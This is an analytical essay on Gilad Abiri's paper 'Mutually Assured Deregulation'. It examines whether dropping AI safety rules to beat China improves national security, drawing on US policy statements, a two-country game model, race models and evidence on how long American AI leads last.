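# "Mutually Assured Deregulation": Gilad Abiri's case against dropping AI safety rules to beat China

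## The argument that safety rules would let China win

The legal scholar Gilad Abiri uses the term "mutually assured deregulation" to describe rival countries dropping their safety rules for artificial intelligence (AI) to get ahead of one another, which leaves all of them less secure. The phrase echoes "mutually assured destruction", the Cold War doctrine of nuclear deterrence. Abiri is an associate professor at Peking University School of Transnational Law and an affiliate of the Information Society Project at Yale Law School. He set out the idea in the paper *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, which he first posted in August 2025.

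"Mutually Assured Deregulation" replies to an argument that politicians and technology companies, especially in the United States, have made since 2022. They argue that safety rules slow the developers who obey them, and that because Chinese developers will not obey American rules, the rules give China the lead. Abiri calls this position the Regulation Sacrifice. He defines it as the belief that in a sprint for frontier AI (the most capable models of the day), every extra month of speed adds more to national security than near-term oversight could add by reducing risk. On this view, a state should delay or weaken its rules until no rival can catch it, a policy Abiri summarizes as "win first, tidy up later".

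Abiri asks whether deregulation delivers the security its defenders promise, so the strength of his reply depends on how accurately he describes what they believe. He sets aside other critics' arguments that there is no AI arms race or that cooperation would serve everyone better.

### The case for speed

People usually make only part of this argument at a time, in a speech or a lobbying document. The full argument has four steps: leadership in AI decides which country holds military and economic power; safety rules slow development; a country that gains a lead now can keep it; and the leader can write the rules later, from a position of strength.

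Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, stated the step about power most plainly at a hearing on May 8, 2025, recorded in the committee's *Winning the AI Race* (2025): "The country that leads in AI will shape the 21st century global order." President Trump had already made it official policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" in Executive Order 14179 of January 23, 2025, the White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He also told officials to review all government actions taken under President Biden's revoked 2023 order on safe AI, and to suspend, revise or rescind any that stood in the way of that goal. By July, in his foreword to the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), the aim had become "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance".

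Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, made an economic case for AI's importance to Cruz's committee. He described AI as a general-purpose technology, like electricity, that changes every part of an economy at once. He said the United States overtook the United Kingdom in the 1800s by using electricity and machine tools more broadly than anyone else. Smith's history does not quite fit the race to the frontier, though, because he thinks the largest gains go to the country that adopts a technology fastest, which need not be the one that invents it. Vice President JD Vance made a military case at the Paris AI summit in February 2025. Abiri quotes his warning that authoritarian regimes had used AI to "strengthen their military, intelligence, and surveillance capabilities".

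Cruz relied on the history of the internet to argue that rules cause delays. Congress deregulated telecommunications in 1996 and put a moratorium on internet taxes in 1998, and by 2000 the country had recorded five straight years of historic highs in productivity gains and investment growth. Europe regulated heavily. Cruz told the hearing that the American and European economies were almost the same size in 1993 and that the American one is now more than 50 percent larger. This is weak evidence about AI safety rules. Cruz credited part of the gap to shale oil and gas, and a comparison of two continents over thirty years cannot isolate the effect of any one kind of rule.

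OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, made a sharper version of this argument in March 2025, when it answered the government's request for ideas for the Action Plan. OpenAI (2025) argued that China benefits from "regulatory arbitrage" whenever an American state passes its own AI law, because states can enforce such laws more easily against American companies than against Chinese ones. It counted 781 AI bills in state legislatures that year. It also argued that a strict copyright rule would handicap American laboratories and gain authors little, because Chinese developers will probably train on protected works whatever the law says. By this reasoning, even a modest rule matters if only one side obeys it and the race is close, though a rule that slowed both sides equally would leave the race as it was.

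OpenAI thought the race was close. It said the Chinese Communist Party was "determined to overtake us by 2030", and took the R1 model from the Chinese company DeepSeek as proof that the American lead "is not wide and is narrowing". Google's *Response* to the same request (2025) also warned that the lead "is not assured".

Both companies meant this as a reason to hurry, but it fits poorly with the argument's next step, that a country that pulls ahead can stay ahead. Google spoke of ensuring that "America's lead endures", and recommended that the government combine export controls with new energy supply and infrastructure to keep a "durable competitive advantage". Abiri lists three mechanisms that defenders of speed often cite. Frontier models need data centres that cost billions of dollars, which followers struggle to match. Export controls keep the best chips from rivals. And customers who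 have built one company's models into their software find it expensive to switch. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, gave an example of the last mechanism when she warned of "another Huawei", a Chinese system that other countries install first and that Washington later wants them to remove. Smith also expected "the fastest first mover" to win export markets.

The speakers say least about the final step, the promise to regulate later. Neither Executive Order 14179 nor Cruz's opening statement contains such a promise. Cantwell did say that "we are going to move fast because we are going to set standards", but she meant standards for the sale and diversion of American chips, not for the safety of models. Trump came closer in September 2026, when he suggested that winning would help with the risks. So the "tidy up later" half of the Regulation Sacrifice is partly Abiri's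 reconstruction. It is charitable to his opponents, because it credits them with a plan for the dangers rather than indifference. A plausible rationale for regulating later is that the leading country can get others to accept limits by offering or withholding access to its chips and models, while a country that has fallen behind has little such leverage.

### Strong and moderate versions

Some people who make this argument see almost any binding safety rule as a handicap. Others take a more moderate view, that governments should avoid the particular rules that slow developers down. Their standard example is a patchwork of differing state laws.

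Cruz holds the strong version of this argument. He told the hearing that rules must not hold back the invention or spread of AI, and he included rules of "the supposedly benign kind". He also objected to non-binding government guidance on best practice, which he called "a wolf in sheep's clothing", and scolded the companies that had supported it. When he announced the hearing, in the Senate Commerce Committee's *Chairman Cruz Announces Full Committee Hearing on May 8th* (2025), he framed the choice as whether to outrace China or "saddle AI developers with European-style regulations". He wanted a "light touch" rather than no law at all, and promised a bill to create a regulatory sandbox, which lets companies try out products under relaxed rules.

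After the hearing, Cruz claimed the industry's support, saying in Fox Business' *China winning AI race would be 'catastrophic,' says Ted Cruz* that all four witnesses had agreed a heavy-handed, EU-style approach would be "disastrous". But he had asked them about that approach, and witnesses who reject it can still support other rules. One of the four, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman, asked at the same hearing for "sensible regulation that does not slow us down", which Abiri quotes from the transcript.

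The Trump administration has mostly adopted the tone of the strong version, but its wording is loose enough to avoid committing to it. "The AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety," Vance said in Paris, as The Washington Times (2025) reported. Yet he warned against "excessive regulation", according to the Los Angeles Times' *JD Vance rails against 'excessive' AI regulation in rebuke to Europe* (2025), a warning almost anyone could endorse. The Action Plan has a section headed "Remove Red Tape and Onerous Regulation", and Kratsios, Sacks and Rubio, who signed its introduction, called the race "America's to win". At the launch, Trump announced a policy of doing "whatever it takes" to lead the world in AI, as TIME reported. In December 2025, in the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), he described Biden's approach as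 an "attempt to paralyze this industry".

OpenAI and Google both belong with the moderates, though one is closer to Cruz than the other. Google asked for federal legislation to override state laws on frontier models. It accepted that government might regulate particular uses of AI in proportion to their risks, but wanted it to step in directly only where "demonstrably necessary". OpenAI also wanted Congress to override the states. In exchange, it offered a federal partnership in which companies would share information about risks on a "purely voluntary and optional basis". It said participants should get relief from state measures, including SB 1047, a Californian bill on the security of frontier models. The stated complaint is about the patchwork of state laws, but the remedy would remove binding state rules on the most capable models without putting a binding federal rule in their place.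 For frontier safety, that comes close to the result Cruz wanted.

Abiri counts Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, among the companies that adopted the language of the race, but his evidence here is weaker. He quotes Anthropic's warning of "serious risks to America's technological leadership", which was about energy supply. In the same submission, Anthropic asked for federal agencies that could rapidly assess any powerful AI system. Meyer (2025), in *American AI companies have very different ideas about regulation*, noted at the time that the big companies did not all want the same things from the Action Plan.

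Abiri finds similar reasoning in Beijing. He quotes Xi Jinping telling the Politburo in 2018 to occupy "the high ground in critical and core AI technologies", and China's ambassador to the United Nations accusing "a certain developed country" of seeking technological hegemony. He concedes that the Chinese evidence is more circumstantial, because outsiders must infer Beijing's motives from speeches and successive drafts of rules. Xi's remarks are also mixed. At a study session in April 2025, he called for mastery of advanced chips but also spoke of AI's "unprecedented risks and challenges".

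### The argument in autumn 2026

By September 2026 some in the industry had changed position. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that developers should slow down so that safety measures could catch up, and Altman and Elon Musk publicly agreed. Trump responded by citing competition with China. "Whoever wins AI wins," he told reporters in Ireland on September 13, as Superville and Tang (2026) reported in *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*. He blamed the warnings on unnamed "negative forces" but acknowledged a need for some regulation, without specifying any. Eight days later he posted the slogan on social media, and he then told the United Nations that his administration rejected any "globalist scheme to control" AI, according to *AI regulation could boost US security and slow China, analysis says* (2026).

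On CNN, also on September 13, Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker of the House, warned that "China will overlap us". Murphy (2026), in *Mike Johnson Punts on Jake Tapper's AI Regulation Question*, presented this as Johnson's forecast of what would happen if the government began to regulate AI development. The fuller quotation in Fox News's *Mike Johnson rejects AI moratorium, warns China could win AI race* (2026) shows that he was talking about a moratorium, which would halt development altogether. Two days later, according to Reuters' *Johnson says no moratorium on AI, would give China competitive edge* (2026), he told reporters that AI companies "can self-regulate", then said in the same exchange that "you need independent auditors" and transparency from developers. He did not say whether the law should require the audits. If he thinks it should, his position is moderate; if not, he is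 closer to Cruz than his talk of guardrails suggests.

In June, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called a Chinese lead America's "biggest risk" on AI (Seth, *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*, 2026). In September he said that if China pulled away, "nothing else would matter" (*Bessent Says it Is Imperative For The U.S. To Win*, 2026). But in November, on the eve of a summit in Shenzhen, he was promoting a dialogue in which the two governments would share methods for testing advanced models and alert each other directly to serious incidents (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Trump had agreed to the alert system in September but balked at new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Bessent accepts that the race decides everything,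 but he does not draw the usual conclusion that testing models before release would lose it.

Many people who fear a Chinese lead also want rules. In his farewell address, Biden insisted that "America — not China — must lead the world" in AI and warned of new threats unless safeguards were in place. Amy Kremer, a Republican National Committee member who chairs the group Humans First, told Fox News that she wanted guardrails for children, workers and national security "while making sure China doesn't win". Amodei told Congress in 2023 that a pause in American development would hand power to adversaries, but three years later he was asking the industry to slow down. Contrary to OpenAI's point about one-sided rules, *AI regulation could boost US security and slow China* argues that stronger American regulation would slow both countries, because China's progress depends closely on the pace of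 American progress.

### The three premises

Abiri argues against the strong version. He holds that it makes strategic sense only if three premises are all true. The moderate version needs only weaker forms of these premises. For example, an opponent of fifty different state laws has to show that the variation among them causes delays, but not that every safety rule does.

- The Durable Lead Assumption is that a country can turn a burst of deregulated speed into a lasting technological gap.
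- The Low Drag Assumption, whose label suggests the opposite of its content, is that safety rules cost enough speed to matter in the race.
- The Net Security Benefit Assumption is that reaching the frontier first adds more security than lightly governed deployment takes away.

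## Abiri's reply, and whether the deregulatory spiral is real

Abiri judges the Regulation Sacrifice by its own goal, national security, without asking its defenders to put privacy, fairness or jobs first. His reply is therefore harder to dismiss than an appeal to other values, but it is also narrower, because a government that wanted looser rules to make products cheaper could accept his whole argument and still loosen them.

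The Regulation Sacrifice needs all three premises, so in principle Abiri has to refute only one, but the premises are not fully independent. He concedes that the sacrifice "might prove rational" if a year of superiority brought decisive benefits, such as a breakthrough in defence or control of the dominant standards. A short lead could then be enough, so refuting the Durable Lead Assumption is not sufficient. He also has to show that a country can do little of lasting value with a short lead. That point belongs to his case against the Net Security Benefit Assumption, which is the longest part of his paper and the part his argument most depends on.

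He organizes that part around a timetable that Dario Amodei gave the Senate in 2023. Misinformation and cyberattacks come first, within about a year. Biological weapons and partly autonomous systems follow within one to three years. The third stage is artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which Abiri means AI that matches or exceeds humans in strategically important domains.

Abiri posted the paper on August 17, 2025, and a revision on November 22, and an edited text followed in early 2026. He softened some claims between versions, changing one that rules "consistently" enhance progress to say that they "often" do. He did not soften others. In the November abstract he still writes that deregulation "guarantees deployment of uncontrollable AGI systems", though nobody could be certain of that about systems that did not yet exist. The edited text also refers in passing to a further premise,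 that decision-makers can track AI progress accurately, but he never lists or tests it. One of its footnotes places a video on file with the Stanford Technology Law Review, which suggests that the journal accepted the paper. Publication there remains unconfirmed, because the journal's front page, which shows volume 29, issue 2, does not list the paper.

### How the spiral would work

The spiral begins when politicians cite a foreign rival as a reason to weaken their own country's rules. Abiri gives an example from January 27, 2025, a week after Trump revoked Biden's order on safe AI. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, wrote that the order had hamstrung American companies with no regard for whether China would do the same to its own. "Obviously not," he added. Abiri finds a "comparable, though not identical" dynamic in Beijing, where officials trim rules that might slow deployment.

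Rivalry also weakens agreements between countries, because each government fears that a binding limit would restrain it more than its competitor. According to Abiri, the US has rejected a global pause and strict caps on frontier models, arguing that authoritarian states would ignore them. It prefers export controls and voluntary pacts with allies. China endorses general principles of responsible development but opposes any framework that might contain its progress. At Britain's Bletchley summit on AI safety in November 2023, the Chinese delegate Wu Zhaohui insisted that all countries have equal rights to develop and use AI. Abiri says the summit's declaration committed its signatories only to meeting again. Company reporting on advanced models under the G7's Hiroshima Process is also voluntary.

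The resulting dangers cross borders, so a state that keeps its own rules still faces danger from a state that drops them. Anyone can copy a model's weights (the numbers that a developer sets by training it) to another country, and false news and engineered pathogens travel just as easily. In Abiri's spiral, this shared harm does not deter states from deregulating, whereas under the nuclear doctrine of mutually assured destruction, the certainty of shared ruin deters both sides from striking first.

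Abiri gives three reasons why governments would keep a policy that makes them all less secure. Technology companies profit from light oversight and play up the foreign threat to keep it. Policymakers who sincerely want security may suffer from zero-sum bias, the tendency to assume that one side's gain must be the other's loss. A race appeals to this bias because it offers a clear enemy and the prospect of victory. The third reason is the security dilemma, in which the steps one state takes to protect itself look threatening to others, and their responses leave everyone worse off. The bias explanation is the most speculative. Abiri supports it with general research on zero-sum thinking and strategic judgment, and he says only that the deeper answer "may lie" there.

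### A two-country game

A simple game, which is not in Abiri's paper, shows how much his argument depends on its premises. Two countries each decide whether to keep their AI safety rules or drop them. A country that deregulates gains an advantage *v*, and its rival loses the same amount. Deregulation also creates danger, which reduces the deregulating country's result by *h* and the other country's by *e*. Suppose, for illustration, that *v* is 3, *h* is 1 and *e* is 4. Each cell of the table gives country A's result, then country B's.

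| | B regulates | B deregulates |
|---|---|---|
| **A regulates** | 0, 0 | −7, 2 |
| **A deregulates** | 2, −7 | −5, −5 |

A ends up 2 points better off by deregulating, whatever B does. It gets 2 instead of 0 if B keeps its rules, and −5 instead of −7 if B drops them. B faces the same choice, so both deregulate. Their advantages then cancel out while the dangers remain, and each ends up at −5 when both could have had 0 by keeping their rules. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side's best individual choice leaves both worse off than if they had cooperated.

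Now suppose *v* is only 0.5. A country that deregulates gains 0.5 and takes on danger worth 1, so it loses 0.5 whatever its rival does. If the rival has already deregulated, the country ends up with −4.5 if it keeps its rules and −5 if it drops them. In general, a country gains from deregulating only when *v* is greater than *h*. The harm from abroad, *e*, does not affect the choice, because a country cannot reduce that harm by dropping its own rules.

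Abiri's three attacks each make it more likely that *v* is less than *h*. *v* is small if leads fade quickly and rules barely slow development, and *h* is large if deployment is dangerous. If he is right, the two countries are not in a prisoner's dilemma. Either would do better to keep its rules, even without a treaty, and their governments have either misjudged the national interest or let companies with other interests steer them. This conclusion is more hopeful than the title "Mutually Assured Deregulation" suggests, but a country that regulates alone still suffers the 4 points of harm that come from its rival. A treaty would still be valuable because it would remove that harm.

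The security dilemma fits this picture less well than zero-sum bias does. States can fall into a security dilemma even when each one understands its situation correctly, as in the version of the game where *v* is 3. If *v* is really 0.5, the dilemma can operate only through mistaken beliefs, because a government that overestimates what its rival can achieve through speed will act as if *v* were 3. If Abiri's opponents are right that *v* is large, the dilemma is real. A country that was the only one to keep its rules would be much worse off, and only an agreement that both countries could verify would get them out of the dilemma.

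The game leaves out time, which matters a great deal in published models of AI races. In *To Regulate or Not* (2020), The Anh Han and colleagues studied developers who choose between taking precautions, which take money and time, and skipping them, which is faster but risks a setback. When a developer can reach supremacy soon, those who skip precautions win and society is worse off. But private and public interests conflict only under some combinations of risk and timing, and in a long race society sometimes does better if developers take more risks. Abiri cites this work for its warning that racing can push developers to neglect safety, but its full results do not support strict rules in every case. He also cites a model by Chan, Papyshev and Yarime in which strict regulation becomes the best policy when foreign competition is strong, but they measure consumer welfare, and his subject is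 security.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models a race between laboratories instead of countries. Each laboratory decides how much of its computing power to use for making its models more capable. Finishing first improves its chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any laboratory wipes out every laboratory's stake. The race starts with AI that can automate machine learning engineering and ends with AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Three competing laboratories finish in 18 months, with a 75 percent probability of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximizes their joint payoff, they would take 69 months, and the probability would fall to 4.1 percent. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a scenario by the forecasting group AI Futures Project, so the model's only result here is the comparison between competing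 and following the common rule.

Gan then asks how much of that fall in risk would come from removing the contest for first place. In the main case, removing the contest before anything else closes more than 90 percent of the gap in catastrophe probability between racing and the common rule. The contest's share of the gap depends on the order of the steps. Averaged over both orders, it is 65 percent, or 44 percent if the probability of catastrophe at full speed is 25 percent instead of 75.

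The contest plays the role of *v* in the two-country game. Gan also shows that it would disappear if every laboratory published its findings immediately, because none could get ahead. Each would then bear the full danger that its own research added, and all would slow to the coordinated pace without any rule requiring it. This is close to a formal version of Abiri's point that a country has little reason to race for a lead it cannot keep. In practice, laboratories publish late and keep some research private, so there is still some reward for getting ahead. Abiri's evidence is for leads that last months, which may or may not be short enough to remove most of the reason to race.

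In the model, when one laboratory slows down alone, its rivals slow down only partly, and the industry gets only part of the safety that a common rule would bring. A country that regulated alone might also get only part of the benefit, but countries and companies have different interests, and Gan covers restraint between countries in a separate paper.

### What governments have done

In a deregulatory spiral, each country would loosen its rules because the other had. That doesn't match the record since 2023. The American federal government dropped safety rules largely on its own, then moved partway back toward oversight in 2026, while China kept binding rules throughout.

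Even in the United States, deregulation met resistance. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most of their AI laws for ten years. The Senate voted 99 to 1 in July to remove the provision. In December Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself. Olivier Sylvain, a Fordham law professor who discussed the order in Hendrix (2025), *A Critical Look at Trump's AI Executive Order*, had already predicted that it would fail in court.

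Hendrix reported that Trump explained the order at the signing by saying there must be a central source of approval for companies that develop AI, which is an odd reason for a deregulator to give. In *The mirage of AI deregulation*, Alondra Nelson (2026), a former acting director of the White House science office, calls the administration's approach one of the most interventionist in American technology policy in a generation, presented in the language of deregulation. She says that the order moved authority over AI from the states to Washington and that Trump described this as clearing away obstacles.

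Events in June 2026 supported her reading. The administration imposed an export ban on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, and the company disabled both for all its customers to comply. Tech Policy Press' *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos* describes experts as baffled and foreign governments as worried that Washington would revoke access to advanced models case by case. Stamos, a former chief security officer of Facebook, organized an open letter from cybersecurity leaders urging the administration to reverse the ban. A government that valued every month of speed above any near-term oversight would hardly have imposed it. But Abiri argues for a different kind of oversight, with shared rules and predictable reviews rather than sporadic enforcement that companies cannot plan for.

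By September the administration was promoting voluntary safety commitments. On September 29 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which commits them to four layers of safety controls and audits. The accord has no penalties and doesn't limit how fast the companies may develop new models. Gan concludes that it will not slow the race, because each laboratory still gains as much as before from speeding up. The audits could lower the risk by increasing safety work. But in his model, even a rule requiring every laboratory to use 25 percent of its computing power for safety, up from 5 percent, would reduce the probability of catastrophe only from 75 to 53.6 percent.

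Europe has loosened some rules too, but mostly because of concerns about cost and investment. In April 2025 the European Commission asked for ideas on making the EU's AI Act less burdensome for smaller companies. That November it proposed postponing the Act's requirements for high-risk uses, such as AI that screens job applicants, by up to sixteen months, partly because the technical standards were not ready. The Act's separate duties for developers of general-purpose models had already taken effect in August. Britain delayed its own AI bill, which Abiri attributes to fear that strict rules would scare off investors. Competition for investment can still weaken safety rules, but it differs from a security race with China.

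China is the hardest case to fit to the deregulatory spiral. Abiri relies mainly on its 2023 measures for generative AI, which produces text, images and other content. Between the draft and the final version, regulators removed a requirement that every service obtain a licence in advance and an accuracy clause that developers could not realistically have met. Reuters judged the result "far less onerous" than the draft. The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang has argued that China's lenient approach may give its companies a short-term advantage over American and European ones. Yet the final measures are binding, and they require companies to register their algorithms, undergo security assessments and keep their output in line with "core socialist values". Companies therefore faced more rules than before, because the measures added to binding rules on recommendation algorithms, in force since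 March 2022, and on synthetic media, issued that November.

Abiri uses the same measures to support two different claims. He first stresses what regulators removed, to show that Beijing takes part in the Regulation Sacrifice. Later he stresses what remained, to show that American companies do not face an unregulated rival, and calls the "wild west" of Chinese AI largely a myth. Both descriptions can be true, but the more he relies on the second, the weaker his evidence for a spiral becomes.

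The timing also counts against a spiral. When Beijing eased its draft in July 2023, Washington was adding safeguards: the Biden administration was collecting safety commitments from AI companies, and Biden signed his order that October. When Trump revoked that order in January 2025, China's generative AI rules had been in force for more than a year, so Sacks was wrong to say that China was "obviously not" restraining its companies. Neither government relaxed its rules because the other had just done so, though each may have reacted to the other's technical progress. Sacks was writing about DeepSeek's R1 model. His mistake does support Abiri's separate claim that the push to deregulate depends partly on misperception.

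Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher whom Abiri cites, makes a broader objection. He argues that China has not been racing toward AGI to dominate its rivals, contrary to what American politicians claim, and that its policy is more concerned with using AI across the economy. The official summary of Xi's April 2025 study session fits this view. Abiri quotes it for its language of competition, but its headline called for AI development "strongly oriented toward applications". Abiri admits that his evidence on Beijing is circumstantial, which matters more here than anywhere else in the paper, because deregulation is mutual only if China is deregulating too. In November 2026 China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems, which would take it further from the pattern Abiri describes.

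His account of international agreements has held up better. Trump had resisted new guardrails in September. After meeting Xi in Shenzhen in November, he said the two had agreed on the need for some "joint guardrails", but he gave no details.

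## How long an AI lead lasts and how much rules slow developers

Abiri argues that even without a deregulatory spiral, the extra speed from dropping safety rules would not give a country a lasting lead, because rivals catch up within months. His main evidence comes from Stanford's 2025 AI Index, an annual survey of the field. On Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two unnamed models' answers, the top American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge, the gap shrank from 17.5 percentage points at the end of 2023 to 0.3 a year later.

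Neither figure is a good measure of a lead. Arena converts votes into chess-style ratings, and the percentage is the difference between two ratings divided by the lower one. The scale's zero point is arbitrary, so the percentage means little by itself. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* put the American lead in March 2026 at 2.7 percent, or 39 rating points. By the standard chess formula, a 39-point lead means voters would prefer the American model in about 56 percent of comparisons. The same report gives the February 2025 lead as 0.4 percent, while the previous edition gave it as 1.7 percent.

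MMLU scores converge when two models answer nearly every question correctly, even if one of them is much better at harder work. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) found this pattern when it tested the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro. On three mathematics tests, V4 scored 96 or 97 percent and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96 to 100 percent. On two tests with unpublished questions, V4 scored 46 percent on abstract puzzles and 44 percent on rewriting software in a different programming language, while GPT-5.5 scored 79 and 78 percent.

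### The gap in months

Estimates in months are more useful for judging how long a lead lasts. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index. By that measure, Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, and the gap ranged from four to 14 months.

In spring 2026, CAISI estimated that DeepSeek's V4 was about eight months behind. Its method estimates each model's ability and each benchmark question's difficulty together. The probability that model *i* solves question *j* is σ(θ*ᵢ* − δ*ⱼ*), where θ is ability, δ is difficulty and σ is an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. A model whose ability equals a question's difficulty has an even chance of solving it. V4 scored about the same as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier. On the benchmarks that DeepSeek chose for its own report, V4 looked only two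 months behind. CAISI belongs to one of the competing governments, but its estimate is the more credible of the two because it committed to its set of tests in advance.

Analysts disagree partly because they measure the lead differently. Laboratories release models at intervals, so a Chinese model rarely matches an American one exactly. The newsletter writer scaling01 explains in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that an analyst can compare the Chinese model with either the next better American model or the next worse one. The better model usually came out later, so choosing it makes the gap look shorter. The writer prefers to fit smooth trend lines to both countries' models, as CAISI does.

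Reports from late 2026 do not show the gap closing. In *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, Ahmed (2026) wrote that Chinese models could lag by up to nine months. According to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026), this Chinese model took 93 days to reach the level of one American model but still trailed the best closed models by 11 to 12 points on a separate index.

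The gap may be wider in skills that matter for security. In July 2026, British and American government testers had Kimi K3, an earlier model from Moonshot AI, attack a simulated company network. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that it reached step 17 of 32 on average, against 28.5 for the strongest American models. On a separate test of turning software flaws into working attacks, it failed to run code of its choice on the target in any of 41 tasks, while the leading models did so in 20 on average. Yet Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack in one of its ten attempts, which only four publicly released closed models had done in earlier tests.

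Abiri is right that Chinese developers match each new level of American ability within months. His figures also suggest that the American lead is shrinking toward zero, but that has not happened. Every model at the frontier of Epoch AI's index since 2023 has been American.

### How capabilities spread

In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, the American law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) argue that a leader's progress often helps its rivals catch up. Their main example is o1, which OpenAI released in September 2024 as its first reasoning model, a model that does extra computation on a problem before it answers. OpenAI said little about its methods, but the release proved that the approach worked, and competitors redirected their efforts toward it. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, four months later, an unusually quick response that equals the shortest gap in Epoch AI's data.

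Rivals can also copy a model's abilities through distillation, which means training another model on its outputs. This costs much less than developing the abilities from scratch. Arbel and Tokson cite Anthropic's account that three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with its models in distillation campaigns. American companies can restrict access in response, and Ahmed counts a crackdown on distillation among the pressures on Chinese laboratories. Protecting a lead this way requires tighter control over customers, which has little to do with deregulation.

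Abiri relies most on falling costs. The price of running a model of a given ability fell from $20 to $0.07 per million tokens (the word fragments that models process) between November 2022 and October 2024. Training a model to the level of GPT-3 cost $4.6 million in 2020 and $450,000 two years later. Cheaper training helps followers match last year's best models, but the leader can use the same savings to build better ones, so falling costs alone do not close the gap.

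Abiri's evidence on other channels is mixed. He notes that developers released 65.7 percent of new foundation models openly in 2023, up from 44.4 percent in 2022. Anyone can build on an open-weight model, because its trained parameters are free to download, but that share includes weak models. A better guide is a second Epoch AI comparison, from May 2026, in which the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January. Abiri also notes that 47 percent of top AI researchers in 2022 had Chinese undergraduate backgrounds. That figure reflects how international the field is but does not measure how much knowledge moved to China. On theft, he cites a relevant 2023 breach that exposed internal details of OpenAI's technology. He also cites the theft of hundreds of thousands of ChatGPT login credentials, which is not relevant because a customer's password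 does not reveal how to build the model.

*AI regulation could boost US security and slow China, analysis says* compares the two countries to a speedboat pulling a water-skier to explain why slower American development would also slow China. Suppose Chinese developers reach each level of ability seven months after the Americans because they have to copy American work. If looser rules let the Americans reach a level two months sooner, the Chinese also reach it two months sooner, and the gap is still seven months. If the Chinese instead make all their progress independently, the gap grows to nine months.

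China is somewhere between these two cases. DeepSeek developed a new training method for R1, and Meta reportedly set up teams to reverse-engineer its techniques, so ideas travel in both directions. The boat comparison also overlooks that if American developers slowed, Chinese developers could keep copying existing American work until they caught up. Only then would they have to advance on their own. American restraint might well slow China, but the US would probably lose some of its lead.

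### Chips and self-improving AI

Some technological leads last for decades. As counterexamples to their own argument, Arbel and Tokson cite stealth aircraft and the machines that use extreme ultraviolet light to print the most advanced chips. The leaders in both fields have stayed ahead because their advantage rests on industrial capacity, enormous investment and manufacturing skill that nobody can learn from a paper. Arbel and Tokson think AI is different because its advances spread through publications, customer access and the hiring of researchers. But AI runs on advanced chips, so a lasting lead in chipmaking can become a lasting lead in AI.

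Abiri doubts that American export controls preserve much of this advantage. He points to DeepSeek, which used export-restricted H800 chips and reported a training cost of about $6 million, against roughly $100 million for its American competitors, although he accepts that the full cost was probably much higher. He also cites a study of thirty semiconductor companies, in which those affected by the controls spent more on research and filed more patents. But neither measure shows how many advanced chips China can make. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, had about 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, quoted in *AI regulation could boost US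 security and slow China*, says China relies on distillation because it is short of computing power, with about a tenth of the American total.

This advantage could last for years. But it comes from factories, capital and export controls, so the United States would keep it even if its developers had to test their models for safety. The Durable Lead Assumption requires the speed gained by dropping safety rules to create a lasting gap of its own.

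If AI takes over AI research, a developer with a lead of a few months could use its models to speed up its research, use the improved models to speed it up again, and pull away. In November 2026 the forecasters at the AI Futures Project all thought that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down. That month METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, calculated that OpenAI's pretraining loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Pretraining loss measures how badly a base model predicts unseen text.

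If ability rose in proportion, which is a large assumption, a seven-month lead would now contain as much progress as about four years did before. OpenAI measured the loss on its own code, which is only one kind of text, and faster improvement does not by itself show that AI did the research behind it. Still, the calculation shows how a lead could stay the same length in months but become far more valuable.

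Arbel and Tokson doubt that such a lead would last. They expect diminishing returns, as in most technologies, and think that hardware and electricity would become the limits. A rival could then catch up once its own systems began to improve themselves. The Horinger estimate weakens the hardware part of this argument, because China's power supply cannot make up for its shortage of chips. Even if Arbel and Tokson are right, the leader could be far ahead for a time. During that period a laboratory could keep its best model for internal research, which would deprive rivals of outputs to distil. Abiri's measurements end in early 2025 and cover only released models, so they cannot rule this out.

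### Do rules slow developers?

Abiri disputes the Low Drag Assumption, which holds that safety rules slow companies enough to matter. He argues that well-designed rules often help companies move faster. The best test would compare companies that face a safety rule with similar companies that do not, but most of his cases compare one way of regulating with another.

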